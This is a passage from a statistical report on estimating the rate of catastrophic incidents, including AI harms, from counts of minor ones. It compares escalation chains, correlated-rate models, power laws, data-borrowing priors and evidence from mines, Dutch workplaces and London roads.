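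In a made-up example, the other rigs' records lead to a shared Beta(2, 198) distribution for the chance that a kick becomes a blowout. A rig with 50 kicks and no blowouts in five years then has an estimated rate of 10 × 2/250, or 0.08 blowouts a year. With 100 kicks, the estimate would be 20 × 2/300, or 0.13. A flat prior would give 0.19 and 0.20 instead. The shared distribution makes the rig's kick count informative about its blowout rate because some kicks on other rigs did become blowouts.

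The pooled rigs must be comparable. *Offshore Drilling Blowout Risk Model* criticizes most risk models for taking accident frequencies from general databases without adjusting them to the well, the equipment and the people involved. Even with comparable rigs, pooling could inform only the step from a kick to a blowout, because before 2010 no rig in the American record could have supplied a prior for the step from a blowout to a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon.

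Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents*, connect near accidents to blowouts through a multinomial likelihood. It gives the probability of seeing n₁ events with the first outcome, n₂ with the second, and so on, when each of N events has exactly one of K outcomes:

P(n₁, …, n_K) = N! / (n₁! × … × n_K!) × p₁^n₁ × … × p_K^n_K

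The outcome probabilities add up to one, so evidence for one outcome is evidence against the others. A run of near accidents therefore raises the estimated number of events but lowers the estimated share that end in a blowout. These effects cancel, as they do in the chain, and only the hierarchical part of the model, which brings in data from elsewhere, can prevent this. Khakzad and colleagues found that their method outperformed conventional approaches when applied to offshore blowouts.

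Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, compared a hierarchical model with a conventional Bayesian one, using Deepwater Horizon as their case. They list three advantages of the hierarchical model: it makes fuller use of sparse data by adding indirect evidence, it can represent differences between data sources, and its estimate responds more to changes in the precursor data. The third is an advantage only if the precursors predict disasters, which a single past accident cannot establish. Gribok and colleagues used a more demanding test, against later failures.

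Later offshore models relax some of the chain's assumptions. Yu, Khan and Veitch (2017), in *A Flexible Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling Technique for Risk Analysis of Major Accidents*, let the parameters depend on one another and vary between sources. Halim (2019) drops the assumption of constant rates after finding that most factors contributing to offshore failures were getting worse over time, while design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis were improving. Yang, Khan and colleagues (2015), in *Risk assessment of rare events*, use the most informative precursor to estimate both how likely a blowout is and how much harm it would do.

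### Rates that vary together

The chain has a fixed direction, from minor to severe. A looser link assumes only that groups with many minor incidents tend to have many severe ones. In the multivariate Poisson-lognormal model, which road-safety researchers have applied to crashes of differing severity, the rate for group g at tier k is

log λ_gk = μ_k + u_gk

Here μ_k is the typical log rate at tier k, and u_gk is group g's deviation from it. A group's deviations at all tiers come from one multivariate normal distribution, whose correlations link the tiers. A multivariate gamma distribution can be used instead. The model requires separate counts for each tier, so each incident is counted only at the highest tier it reached.

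If the groups vary equally at both tiers and the correlation is ρ, a group with ten times the typical minor rate will have about 10^ρ times the typical severe rate. With ρ = 1 the severe rate is ten times the typical one, as it would be if every group had the same escalation probability. With ρ = 0.8 it is 6.3 times, with ρ = 0.3 it is twice, and with ρ = 0 the minor rate doesn't help predict the severe rate.

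The analyst can't learn the correlation ρ from a single group observed once, because one minor count and one severe count make a single point on a graph, and lines of every slope pass through a single point. In the model, ρ affects the counts only through the prior for the two rates, and one pair of counts cannot separate it from the unknown typical rates. Splitting the record into years provides more points, but growing use of AI would raise the counts at every tier together. If exposure is poorly measured, that growth would look like a link between tiers.

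Even with several groups, an analyst may learn little about how the tiers are related. If seven kinds of AI harm showed a correlation of 0.5 between their minor and severe log rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.41 to 0.91, even if all 14 rates were known exactly. Adding more groups doesn't help when the severe tier is empty in every group, because the severe counts do not vary.

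An analyst can also build the dependence directly into the priors with a copula, a function C that joins two separate distributions, F₁ and F₂, into a joint one:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

In 1995, Bier and Yi published a Bayesian method for analysing dependencies in precursor data. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) considers safety systems like the condenser at Dresden. An accident may damage or strain such a system, so its failure probability then differs from the one in normal conditions. The two probabilities should still be correlated, since the components are the same. Yi and Bier used copulas to construct joint priors with this correlation and updated them with hypothetical precursor data, which demonstrates the calculation but cannot test its accuracy.

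One of the simplest copulas is enough to show how much depends on the assumed dependence. Let the two failure probabilities have the same prior, and let there be a probability θ that they are equal and 1 − θ that they are unrelated. After tests in normal conditions, the estimated failure probability in an accident is

θ × (posterior mean in normal conditions) + (1 − θ) × (prior mean)

If the prior is Beta(1, 99) and the system passes 900 tests without a failure, the estimate for normal conditions drops from 0.01 to 0.001. For accident conditions it drops to 0.0019 if θ is 0.9, but only to 0.0055 if θ is 0.5. The tests provide no evidence about θ, because their results are equally probable whether the two failure probabilities are equal or unrelated. However many tests the system passes, the estimate for accident conditions cannot fall below (1 − θ) times the prior mean.

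### A curve through the tiers

When no group has had a severe incident, the analyst can assume that the upper steps of the scale resemble the lower ones. A power law does this with two parameters. If λ(x) is the rate of incidents that cause harm of at least x, then

λ(x) = λ(x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α)

where x₀ is the lowest level of harm in the data and α determines how quickly the rate falls. If each tier is ten times as harmful as the one below, every escalation probability equals 10^(−α). With α = 1, one incident in ten escalates at each step, and with α = 1.5 one in 32 does.

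This assumption makes minor incidents very informative. With exact measurements of the harm from 400 incidents and an α of about 1, the 95% margin of error on α is about 0.1. Three tiers up, that becomes a factor of two in either direction, which is far more precise than the chain's estimate under a flat prior. All of the extra precision comes from assuming that the same power law holds beyond the data.

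Minor incidents can also push the estimate in the wrong direction. In the year with 400, 40, 4 and no incidents at the four tiers, there were 444 opportunities to escalate and 44 escalations, so a single escalation probability for all steps would be 0.099. The estimated catastrophic rate is 400 × 0.099³, or 0.39 a year. If better reporting doubles the minor count to 800, the shared probability falls to 44/844, or 0.052. The estimated catastrophic rate then falls to 0.11 a year, less than a third of the earlier figure, even though only the reporting of minor incidents has changed. Checking the fit would probably not reveal the problem, because the new curve implies about two severe incidents where the record has four, and chance could easily account for the difference.

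One protection against underreporting is to leave out the smallest incidents. *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector* (Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg) applies a Bayesian hierarchical model only to accidents in fossil-fuel supply that killed at least five people. It also analyses Chinese coal mining and supply separately, because accidents before 1994 were heavily underreported. A higher threshold makes the remaining counts more reliable, but it leaves fewer incidents to analyse and loses some of the advantage of using minor ones.

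### A cause that acts on every tier

The fourth link replaces the assumed correlation with something the analyst can measure. If x is a feature of a group or a period, such as the amount of work its systems do without supervision, the rate at tier k is

log λ_k = μ_k + β_k x

where β_k is the strength of the effect at that tier. When the feature changes, the estimates at all tiers change with it, including the empty ones.

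Tewari and Paiva's model links the incident rate to the share of acts that are unsafe. Workers and inspectors at the sites record safe and unsafe acts whether or not an incident follows. The model combines the unsafe shares from different kinds of observation, estimating a weight for each kind, and makes the incident rate proportional to the result. A separate part distributes the incidents across the six levels of injury, so if the share of unsafe acts doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of incidents doubles at every level, including deaths.

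The model assumes equal effects at every severity level, and the effect cannot be estimated separately for a tier without incidents. A record with no severe incidents is compatible with any value of β_k for the severe tier, provided that the typical rate μ_k is low enough. The analyst therefore has to take the value from the lower tiers or from experts.

Tewari and Paiva tested their method on simulated data and showed that it could handle real data from large maintenance projects at a petrochemical plant. They limit it mainly to behavioural hazards and exclude risks from processes and equipment, which they say good design usually controls. Blowouts and core melts often involve those excluded risks, so the share of unsafe acts may be a much better guide to injuries than to disasters.

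## How far does the estimate move when the assumed link changes?

Estimates for the most severe tier can differ a hundredfold depending on the link an analyst assumes, even when they use the same incident record. For example, in an invented ten-year record, 1,000 incidents reach tier 1, 100 reach tier 2, 10 reach tier 3 and none reaches tier 4.

### Five estimates from one record

An analyst who ignores the lower tiers has only tier 4's count of zero. With the neutral gamma prior of shape 0.5, the estimate is 0.5/10, or 0.05 incidents a year.

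The escalation-chain estimate starts from the tier-3 rate of one incident a year. With a flat prior on the probability of escalating from tier 3 to tier 4, ten tier-3 incidents that went no further give a posterior mean probability of 1/12, so the tier-4 rate is 0.083 a year. If the analyst instead assumes that every step has the same escalation probability, nearly all the evidence comes from the lower steps. Across all steps, 110 of 1,110 opportunities to escalate led to an escalation, so the common probability is 0.099 and the tier-4 rate is about 0.10 a year.

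Expert judgement can replace the counts at the last step. Experts might believe that only one tier-3 incident in 100 would go on to tier 4, because one more safeguard would have to fail. That gives a rate of 0.01. Or they might believe that tier-4 harm has a separate cause, such as a deliberate attack, which hardly ever produces lesser incidents. The lower tiers are then irrelevant, and the estimate is the rate the experts give for that cause, here 0.001.

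| Assumption | Tier-4 incidents a year | One incident in | Chance of ten empty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own count only, gamma prior of shape 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.61 |
| Flat prior on the last escalation | 0.083 | 12 years | 0.43 |
| Same escalation probability at every step | 0.10 | 10 years | 0.37 |
| Last escalation judged to be 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years | 0.90 |
| Separate cause, expert rate | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.99 |

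The record is consistent with all five rates. Even at the highest, the chance of seeing no tier 4 incidents in ten years is more than one in three.

The uncertainty interval around each estimate doesn't include doubt about the link, because the analyst calculates it as if the link were true. The 95% interval from tier 4's own count runs from 0.00005 to 0.25 a year and contains all five estimates. With a common escalation probability, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.16 and excludes three of the other four estimates. It is narrow only because the analyst assumes that one probability applies to every step.

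### One tier further up

Suppose the scale also has a tier 5, which no incident has reached either. If each step has its own flat prior, the mean probability that a tier-4 incident escalates stays at one half, because there have been no tier-4 incidents. The tier-5 estimate is then 0.083 × 1/2, or about 0.042 a year. If all steps share the common probability of 0.099, the estimate is about 0.010 a year.

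The flat prior gave the slightly lower rate at tier 4, but at tier 5 its rate is more than four times the other. The two rates nearly agreed at tier 4 by coincidence, because ten tier-3 incidents without an escalation lowered the flat prior's escalation probability from one half to 1/12, close to the common probability. There are no incidents at the next step to lower it. At a sixth tier, the rate would be about 0.021 with the flat prior and 0.001 with the common probability.

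Even more oddly, using tier 4's own count with the gamma prior gives it the same rate as tier 5, 0.05, because neither tier had an incident in ten years.

An analyst who calls one of these assumptions cautious therefore has to say for which tier. Few people would expect half of all tier-4 incidents to reach tier 5. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that priors meant to carry little information can put weight on values known to be unlikely.

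### Averaging over links

An analyst who can't choose between links can average over them. The analyst first gives each link a prior weight, which is their probability that it is the right one. They multiply this weight by the probability of the observed count under that link, then rescale the products to add up to one.

Take the highest and lowest rates, 0.10 and 0.001, with equal prior weights. (The rate of 0.10 can come from the two lower steps alone, where 110 of 1,100 opportunities led to an escalation, so this calculation doesn't use the empty tier twice.) Ten years without a tier-4 incident have a probability of e^(−1), or 0.37, at the higher rate and e^(−0.01), or 0.99, at the lower one. The weight on the higher rate becomes

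0.37 / (0.37 + 0.99) = 0.27

and the average rate is 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.001, or about 0.028 a year. That is one incident in 36 years.

This figure depends mostly on the starting weights. Ten years without an event divide the odds on the higher rate by 2.7, whatever the starting odds, but analysts can easily disagree about those starting odds by a much larger factor.

| Prior weight on the rate of 0.10 | Weight after ten empty years | Average rate a year |
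|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.077 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.028 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.0014 |

With equal weights, ten years of data lower the average from 0.051 to 0.028. Changing the prior weight from 90% to 10% lowers the average by a factor of almost 16.

The average also depends on which candidate links the analyst includes. If the analyst adds the judged escalation probability of 0.01 and weights the three links equally, the average falls to 0.021. Adding more low-rate links, again with equal weights, would lower it further without any new evidence.

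The average rate of 0.028 is also easy to misuse, because neither link gives a rate close to it. To find the chance of at least one tier-4 incident in the next ten years, the analyst should calculate it for each rate and then average the results, which gives 18%. Putting 0.028 straight into the Poisson formula gives 24%. Reporting both rates with their weights avoids this mistake and shows readers which judgement to question.

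### Links of intermediate strength

Lower tiers can be partly informative about tier 4. *A Bayes Linear Bayes Method for Estimation of Correlated Event Rates* (Quigley, Wilson and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which the strength of the link is a number between 0 and 1. One use the paper gives is for accidents at railway stations, where the rates of minor injuries, major injuries and deaths may be correlated because the passengers share an environment. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the study of British train derailments.

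The model gives each event rate a gamma prior with shape r and rate parameter φ/h. The scaling factor h is an expert's estimate of how much more or less frequent one type of event is than another. A multivariate gamma distribution joins the priors, with the same correlation ρ between every pair of event rates. Given the event rates, the counts are independent Poisson draws.

Schwarzenegger (2023), in *An Investigation of Estimation Performance for a Multivariate Poisson-Gamma Model*, uses minor and major accidents at one location as a motivating example. For two processes with equal scaling factors, n events in the process of interest and exposure t for each, the posterior mean is

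(n + r + E[K]) / (t + φ/(1 − ρ))

K is a hidden number that acts like extra events added to both processes, and E[K] is its expected value given both counts. When ρ is 0, K is zero and the formula reduces to (n + r)/(t + φ), the separate estimate for each process. As ρ approaches 1, the estimate approaches (n₁ + n₂ + r)/(2t + φ), as if all the events had come from a single process.

Between these limits, the estimate can be lower than it is at either limit, or higher than at either. In an example from Quigley and colleagues, r is 10 and φ and t are both 1, so the analyst expects ten events from each of two processes, but the second has only six. The table shows the estimate for the first process if it has no events or two.

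| Events in the first process | Correlation 0 | Lowest estimate | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.86, near correlation 0.5 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.78, near correlation 0.6 | 6.00 |

With two events, an analyst who tried only the two extreme values of the correlation would get 6.00 both times and might conclude that the correlation made no difference.

The second process had fewer events than expected, which suggests that rates in general are lower than the prior implied. When the correlation is weak, this lowers the first estimate. But the second process had more events than the first, six compared with two, so it raises the first estimate as the correlation approaches 1 and the counts merge.

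The paper proves that a minimum exists if the separate estimate is lower than the merged one and the geometric mean of the other processes' separate estimates is lower than the prior mean. If both inequalities are reversed, there is a maximum. Every estimate in a pool can fall at first as the correlation increases, and so can their total, even if all of them eventually rise. An analyst therefore has to calculate the estimate across the whole range of correlations.

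The dip in this example is less than 4%, but correlation can have a larger effect. Quigley and colleagues also applied the model to disguised industrial data on two kinds of equipment failure among more than 2,500 customers and estimated a correlation of 0.57. Compared with a model that used the same priors but no correlation, the estimated failure rates were on average 23% lower for one kind of failure and 25% lower for the other.

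Applying the model to tiers 3 and 4 of the invented record shows which of its inputs matters most. Let r and φ both be 1, so that the prior mean for tier 3 is one incident a year, and let experts judge tier-4 incidents to be either a tenth or a hundredth as frequent. The model needs separate counts, which are ten incidents that stopped at tier 3 and none at tier 4. The estimated tier-4 rates are:

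| Correlation | Scaling factor 0.1 | Scaling factor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0091 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.0093 |
| 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.0097 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.0099 |

Varying the correlation across its full range less than doubles the estimate with the larger scaling factor and raises it by only 9% with the smaller one. Switching from the larger factor to the smaller divides the estimate by between five and nine. The scaling factor comes from the experts, and a tier with no incidents provides little evidence for checking it.

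### What a wrong correlation costs

Schwarzenegger calculated how much accuracy an analyst gains or loses by assuming a correlation, using the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true rates. The calculation is for two processes with equal expected counts, each observed for one period, and enough similar pairs to determine the shared prior.

Estimating the rates separately gives an error of 0.50 times the prior's shape parameter, whatever the true correlation. Merging the counts reduces this to 0.33 if the rates are perfectly correlated but increases it to 0.78 if they are uncorrelated. The error from merging is (7 − 4ρ)/9 times the shape parameter, where ρ is the true correlation, so merging is better than estimating separately only when ρ is above about 0.63.

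Schwarzenegger suggests that analysts who have no idea of the correlation assume 0.6 in most cases, because this limits the worst relative increase in error. The suggestion is based on simulations and is not a finding about how accidents correlate. The simulations gave both processes the same expected count, whereas counts usually differ at least tenfold between severity tiers.

Estimating the correlation from data takes many pairs of counts, which a single AI incident record can't provide. Even when Quigley and colleagues simulated 100 pairs with a true correlation of 0.2, their method returned 0.29.

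A correlation also doesn't specify where in the range of rates the dependence is strongest. Schwarzenegger compares several copulas for this reason. Dependence is strongest among high rates in the Gumbel copula and among low rates in the Clayton copula. If the Gumbel form applied to AI developers, those with very high rates of minor incidents would tend to have very high rates of severe ones, but a very low minor rate would be weaker evidence of safety. Under the Clayton form, a very low minor rate would be more informative than a very high one.

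### Letting the data set the amount of borrowing

Medical statisticians often have a large trial of a drug in adults and a small one in children. They have developed priors that borrow more from the adult trial when the two agree and less when they conflict. In the invented record, the two lower steps (110 escalations in 1,100 opportunities) could serve as the adult trial, and the last step (none in 10) as the children's trial.

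A power prior raises the likelihood of the older data to a power *a* between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores those data and 1 gives them full weight. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes this as adding *a* times the number of earlier patients to the new trial, and notes that the main criticism of the method is that *a* is hard to choose. For the invented record, a power of 0.1 would count the lower steps as 11 escalations in 110 opportunities.

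The analyst can put a prior on *a* and let the two data sets update it, but the prior may barely change. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) proves this for normally distributed estimates and shows that it holds approximately for proportions. If the prior on *a* is Beta(p, q), perfect agreement between the data sets can change it to Beta(p + 1/2, q) at most, even when both are infinitely large. A flat prior on *a* has a mean of 0.5, and perfect agreement can raise that only to 0.6.

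Pawel and colleagues suggest that the reason is the number of data sets, since two are too few to estimate how much data sets vary, however many patients each one contains. *ANPP (2024)*, which extends the method to several earlier data sets, cites a more favourable result. Under some conditions, the most probable value of *a* is near one when the data sets agree closely. Both results can be true, because the distribution can remain wide even when its most probable value is near one.

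Conflict between data sets can reduce the power *a* much further, but an empty tier creates very little conflict. The probability of no escalations in ten opportunities is 0.350 if *a* is 1 and 0.364 if *a* is 0.1. These probabilities are so similar that the last step provides almost no evidence about how much to borrow, and the posterior for *a* stays close to its prior.

Commensurate priors let the old and new data have different true values. The new true value follows a normal distribution centred on the old one, with a precision τ that the analyst estimates. When the data conflict, the estimate of τ falls, the distribution widens and the old data count for less. But τ also needs a prior, which largely determines the estimate of τ when the new data are sparse.

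A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior from the old data with a vaguer one, the robust component, which takes over if the old data turn out to be misleading. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, compare this to model averaging. If w is the prior weight on the informative component, the updated weight is

w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂)

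where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the new data under the informative and robust components. This is the same calculation as the average over links.

In the invented record, the informative component is a Beta(110, 990) distribution for the last escalation probability, and m₁ is 0.35. Suppose the robust component is a flat prior and the starting weights are equal. Under the flat prior, the expected number of escalations in ten opportunities is five, and the probability of an empty tier is only 1/11. The weight on the informative component rises from 50% to 79%, and the estimated tier-4 rate is 0.096 a year. The absence of tier-4 incidents increases the analyst's confidence in a fairly high escalation probability only because the flat prior has an even higher mean.

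If the robust component is instead Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has a mean of 0.01, it gives the empty tier a probability of 0.93. The weight on the informative component falls to 27%, and the estimated rate drops to 0.031. Changing a component that the analyst added as a safeguard has changed both the size of the estimate and whether the data raise or lower the weight.

Weru and colleagues found similar sensitivity in clinical trials, where the mixture weight and the centre, spread and shape of the robust component all strongly affected the results. They also warn against making the robust component very vague, because it then spreads its probability so thinly that the informative component gets a high weight even when that component conflicts with the data.

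Ten opportunities without an escalation cannot be strong evidence against borrowing, whichever robust component is used. The informative component gives that outcome a probability of 0.35, and a robust component can give it a probability of at most 1, so the odds on the informative component can fall by a factor of at most 2.9.

### When borrowing helps

*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of these methods, simulated trials based on six real drugs. No method was best by every measure. When the old and new effects agreed, merging the data cut the mean squared error to 8% of that from the new trial alone. When the drug had no effect in the new population, merging made the error 2.7 times as large. Commensurate priors were the safest, with errors typically about 70% of the new trial's in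 the first case and 98% in the second, but with one choice of prior on τ their error could still reach about 2.5 times that of the new trial alone.

For most methods, borrowing reduced the error only if the true difference between the populations was less than about 1.5 standard errors of the new estimate. A difference that small is hard to detect in the new trial's data, so the analyst can't reliably tell from those data whether borrowing is making the estimate worse.

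An empty tier makes this much worse. With ten opportunities and an escalation probability near 0.10, the standard error is about 0.095, so every true probability from 0 to 0.24 is within one and a half standard errors of 0.10. By this standard, borrowing the value from the lower steps would look safe even if the true probability were one in 10,000 and the estimate were 1,000 times too high, so squared error is a poor measure when the order of magnitude matters.

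Borrowed data also have more influence when the new data are sparse. In simulations based on a multiple sclerosis drug, a lower relapse rate left fewer events in the new trial, and the influence of the unchanged adult data on the merged estimate rose from the equivalent of 514 participants to 676. In simulations based on an asthma drug, Fauvel and colleagues had to exclude trials in which either group had no events, because the ratio they were estimating was then undefined. This affected at most 1.8% of the trials in any design, but the top severity tier of AI incidents normally has no events.

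Fauvel and colleagues recommend supporting the choice of method with outside evidence that the effects are consistent. The FDA likewise says that deciding how much to borrow takes knowledge of the field as well as statistics, because it involves judging whether the earlier data are relevant. For the invented record, that means knowing what would turn a tier-3 incident into a tier-4 one, and whether the same thing causes escalation between the lower tiers.

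## Do minor and severe accidents share causes?

Any model that links severity tiers assumes that minor and severe incidents share some causes. Workplace and road accident records are long enough to test this, with many thousands of minor injuries and hundreds of deaths. In these records, the numbers of minor and severe accidents tend to rise and fall together, in large part because larger sites have more accidents of every kind. The proportion of accidents that are severe depends heavily on the type of hazard.

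### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor and severe accidents share causes goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American safety pioneer who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to *Examining the foundation* in Safety+Health, he proposed that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

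In Heinrich's figures, 330 accidents reach at least the lowest tier, 30 reach at least minor injury and one reaches major injury. The probability of escalation is therefore one in 11 at the first step and one in 30 at the second. A single probability fitted to both steps would predict about 2.4 major injuries instead of one, so even Heinrich's own figures do not fit neatly with a model that assumes the same probability at every step.

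Heinrich based the ratio on about 50,000 incidents, but nobody can check it because his data are no longer available. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) adds that it is unclear whether the incidents came from one workplace or a whole industry. If they came from many workplaces, the ratio averages over different hazards and need not hold for any one of them.

A ratio between the counts of minor and severe accidents does not imply that they share causes, and writers disagree about whether Heinrich thought they did. Salminen, Saari and colleagues, in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, say he claimed that minor and major injuries have identical causes. *Beyond the Safety Triangle*, a white paper, argues that he described only a ratio. It quotes a passage denying common causes and says Heinrich wrote it 50 years after producing the triangle. Heinrich died in 1962, so someone else must have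 written it. Busch's (2019) thesis, *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, finds that modern safety writers often credit Heinrich with claims that his texts do not support.

According to *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016), Heinrich originally stated his ratio without qualification, but by 1959 he had narrowed it to similar incidents with similar causes involving the same person. The narrower claim does not cover whether fewer cut fingers in a refinery would mean fewer explosions.

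### The case for common causes and the case against

Suppose a badly secured load falls from a shelf. Whether it hits the floor, a foot or a head depends on where people are standing. Anything that keeps such loads from falling reduces all three outcomes in the same proportion. The harmless falls are then the best evidence about the fatal ones, because they have the same cause and are far more common. The same reasoning could apply across different hazards if poor training or maintenance made all of them more likely at once.

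The opposing argument is that the hazard largely determines how bad an accident can be. Tripping on a level floor seldom kills anyone, whereas an explosion often does. If most minor injuries come from hazards that rarely kill, we can learn little about deaths by counting those injuries. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that there are few if any causal links between minor and major accidents, and that working on the minor ones draws attention away from the hazards that kill.

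The triangle's shape cannot show whether minor and severe accidents share causes. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out that most countries' accident statistics have roughly this shape. But two unrelated hazards, one causing many bruises and the other a few deaths, would also produce it when their records are combined.

Direct comparisons of causes have given mixed results. Salminen and colleagues investigated 99 serious accidents at the scene and found that the 20 fatal ones differed from the rest in type and contributing factors. This favours separate causes, but 20 fatal accidents is a small sample, and they were compared with other serious accidents, not minor ones. Wright and van der Schaaf, however, studied British railways and found consistent causes at high and low severity.

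### Deaths in American mines

In the largest of these tests, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The records included 668 mine-years with at least one death, counting each year at each mine separately.

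Their results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death in the following year by 1.10.

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
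| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicts deaths when considered on its own. After the adjustment, only disabling injuries and events without injury remain statistically significant predictors.

A second analysis shows that much of the association comes from exposure. A big mine has more sprains and more deaths than a small one, even if the two kinds of accident have nothing else in common. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year as mines that lost none. Adjusting only for hours worked reduced this to 2.7 times. For mines that lost between one and 16 days, the same adjustment reduced the odds ratio from 2.55 to 0.95, which is no detectable effect.

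Mines that were about to have a fatal year had nearly seven times as many events without injury per 200,000 hours worked as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries with lost days. The likely reason is that mines have to report an event that injures nobody only if it is on a list of dangerous types, such as fires, roof falls and trapped workers. About three-quarters of the no-injury events in the data were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, and Yorio and Moore remark that these could easily have killed someone.

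So the near misses that predicted deaths were mostly of a kind that kills miners. But some of the effect may arise because underground mines are more dangerous. Roof falls happen underground, nearly half the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, and the models did not adjust for the type of mine.

The reporting rules also invert the part of the triangle below fatalities. For every fatal mine-year, the record contains 149 injuries with lost days, 71 lesser injuries and 33 events without injury. Escalation probabilities estimated from these counts would make it seem that most incidents injure someone.

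Even the order of the tiers depended on how Yorio and Moore defined severity. Under the regulator's categories, injuries with no lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost days. When they instead grouped mines by the number of days lost, mines with more lost days had higher odds of a death, as expected. However, they had tried various cut-off points and kept those that marked noticeable changes in the effect, so this pattern partly reflects how they chose the cut-offs.

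Yorio and Moore did not find a fixed ratio between severity tiers. They equate one disabling injury with about 83 events without injury, but odds ratios multiply, so 25 events at 1.08 each are enough to match one disabling injury at 6.63. With the adjusted figures, the number is 16. They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. This goes further than the data, which show that minor incidents and deaths are associated but not whether a mine that prevented its minor injuries would have fewer deaths.

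### Dutch accidents sorted by hazard

Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014), in *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, sorted 23,030 accidents in a Dutch database into 36 types of hazard, so each hazard can be examined separately. Each accident killed, permanently injured or hospitalised someone. Such accidents make up about 1% of all workplace accidents in the Netherlands.

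The other 99% are a different mix of accidents. Falls on level ground and muscle strain are prominent among them but account for only 3.5% and 0.4% of the victims of serious accidents. The largest group of serious victims, 21%, came into contact with moving machine parts. A count of all minor accidents would therefore give a lot of weight to hazards that contribute little to serious accidents.

The hazards also changed independently of one another. On the fitted trend lines, the number of people seriously hurt by moving machine parts fell from about 543 to 307 a year over the 12 years. The number trapped between a machine and another object, or between objects that a machine was moving, rose from about 49 to 113. Falls from ladders averaged 166 a year and did not change significantly. Nine of the 36 hazards accounted for nearly all of the overall decline.

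Causes that seem likely to affect every hazard were also concentrated in particular hazards. Accidents to which lack of competence contributed had about 30 fewer victims each year, and roughly half of that reduction was in accidents involving moving machine parts. This is some evidence that organisational causes can extend beyond a single hazard, but not that they affect all hazards equally.

The same data also support a single ratio, because deaths made up between 3.3% and 4.4% of the victims every year, about as much variation as chance alone would produce. An analyst who predicted deaths from the total number of serious victims would have done reasonably well throughout the period. But the ratio compares only two neighbouring severity tiers, in a country whose mix of work changed slowly. A stable overall ratio also doesn't imply that halving one kind of accident would halve deaths.

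The Dutch evidence shows that the seriousness of an accident depends on its type of hazard, which is a good reason to separate the types. The ratio of minor to serious accidents might also be steadier within each type than across all of them, but the evidence does not establish that it is constant. Bellamy and colleagues postulate that minor and serious accidents of the same type have the same kinds of causes, but they had no comparably detailed data on minor accidents to test this.

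### Crashes around London

Road crashes allow a cleaner comparison of causes, because slight, serious and fatal accidents happen on the same roads. *Predicting accident frequency at their severity levels*, by Wang, Quddus and Ison, covers the M25, London's orbital motorway, and the major roads around it. Excluding accidents at junctions, these roads had 10,748 slight, 1,293 serious and 213 fatal accidents from 2003 to 2007.

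The study compared three models. The first assumes that the same proportion of accidents is fatal on every road, which amounts to a single escalation probability. The second is the multivariate Poisson-lognormal model, in which the rates at different severities vary together from road to road. The third, the study's own, first estimates the total number of accidents on each stretch of road, then uses the circumstances of the individual accidents, such as traffic and weather, to estimate what share was slight, serious or fatal.

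The table shows the average error of each model, in accidents per stretch of road per year.

| Severity | Fixed proportion | Rates that vary together | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.261 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Serious | 0.794 | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Slight | 1.716 | 1.633 | 1.688 |

The fixed proportion does worst, but for fatal accidents its error is only about 5% larger than the others'. This small gap is weak evidence that the choice of link hardly matters, because average error is a poor measure for such rare events. The average stretch of road had only 0.16 fatal accidents a year, so a model that predicted none anywhere would have had an average error of 0.16 and beaten all three. Wang and colleagues also calculated the error on the data they had used to fit the models.

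The models differ much more when they are used to guide a decision. Wang and colleagues ranked stretches of road by the expected cost of accidents per kilometre driven, with a fatal accident counting for over 80 times as much as a slight one. Of the 20 most dangerous stretches under the two-stage model, nine were not in the top 20 under the fixed proportion, and seven were not in the top 20 under the model with correlated rates.

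It is unclear how much modeling the correlation between severity levels helps. Advocates argue that data from each level can improve estimates for the others, but Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Lan and Persaud in which separate models for each level fitted better. One possible reason is that the same cause can affect severity levels differently, as in one example from the M25 results.

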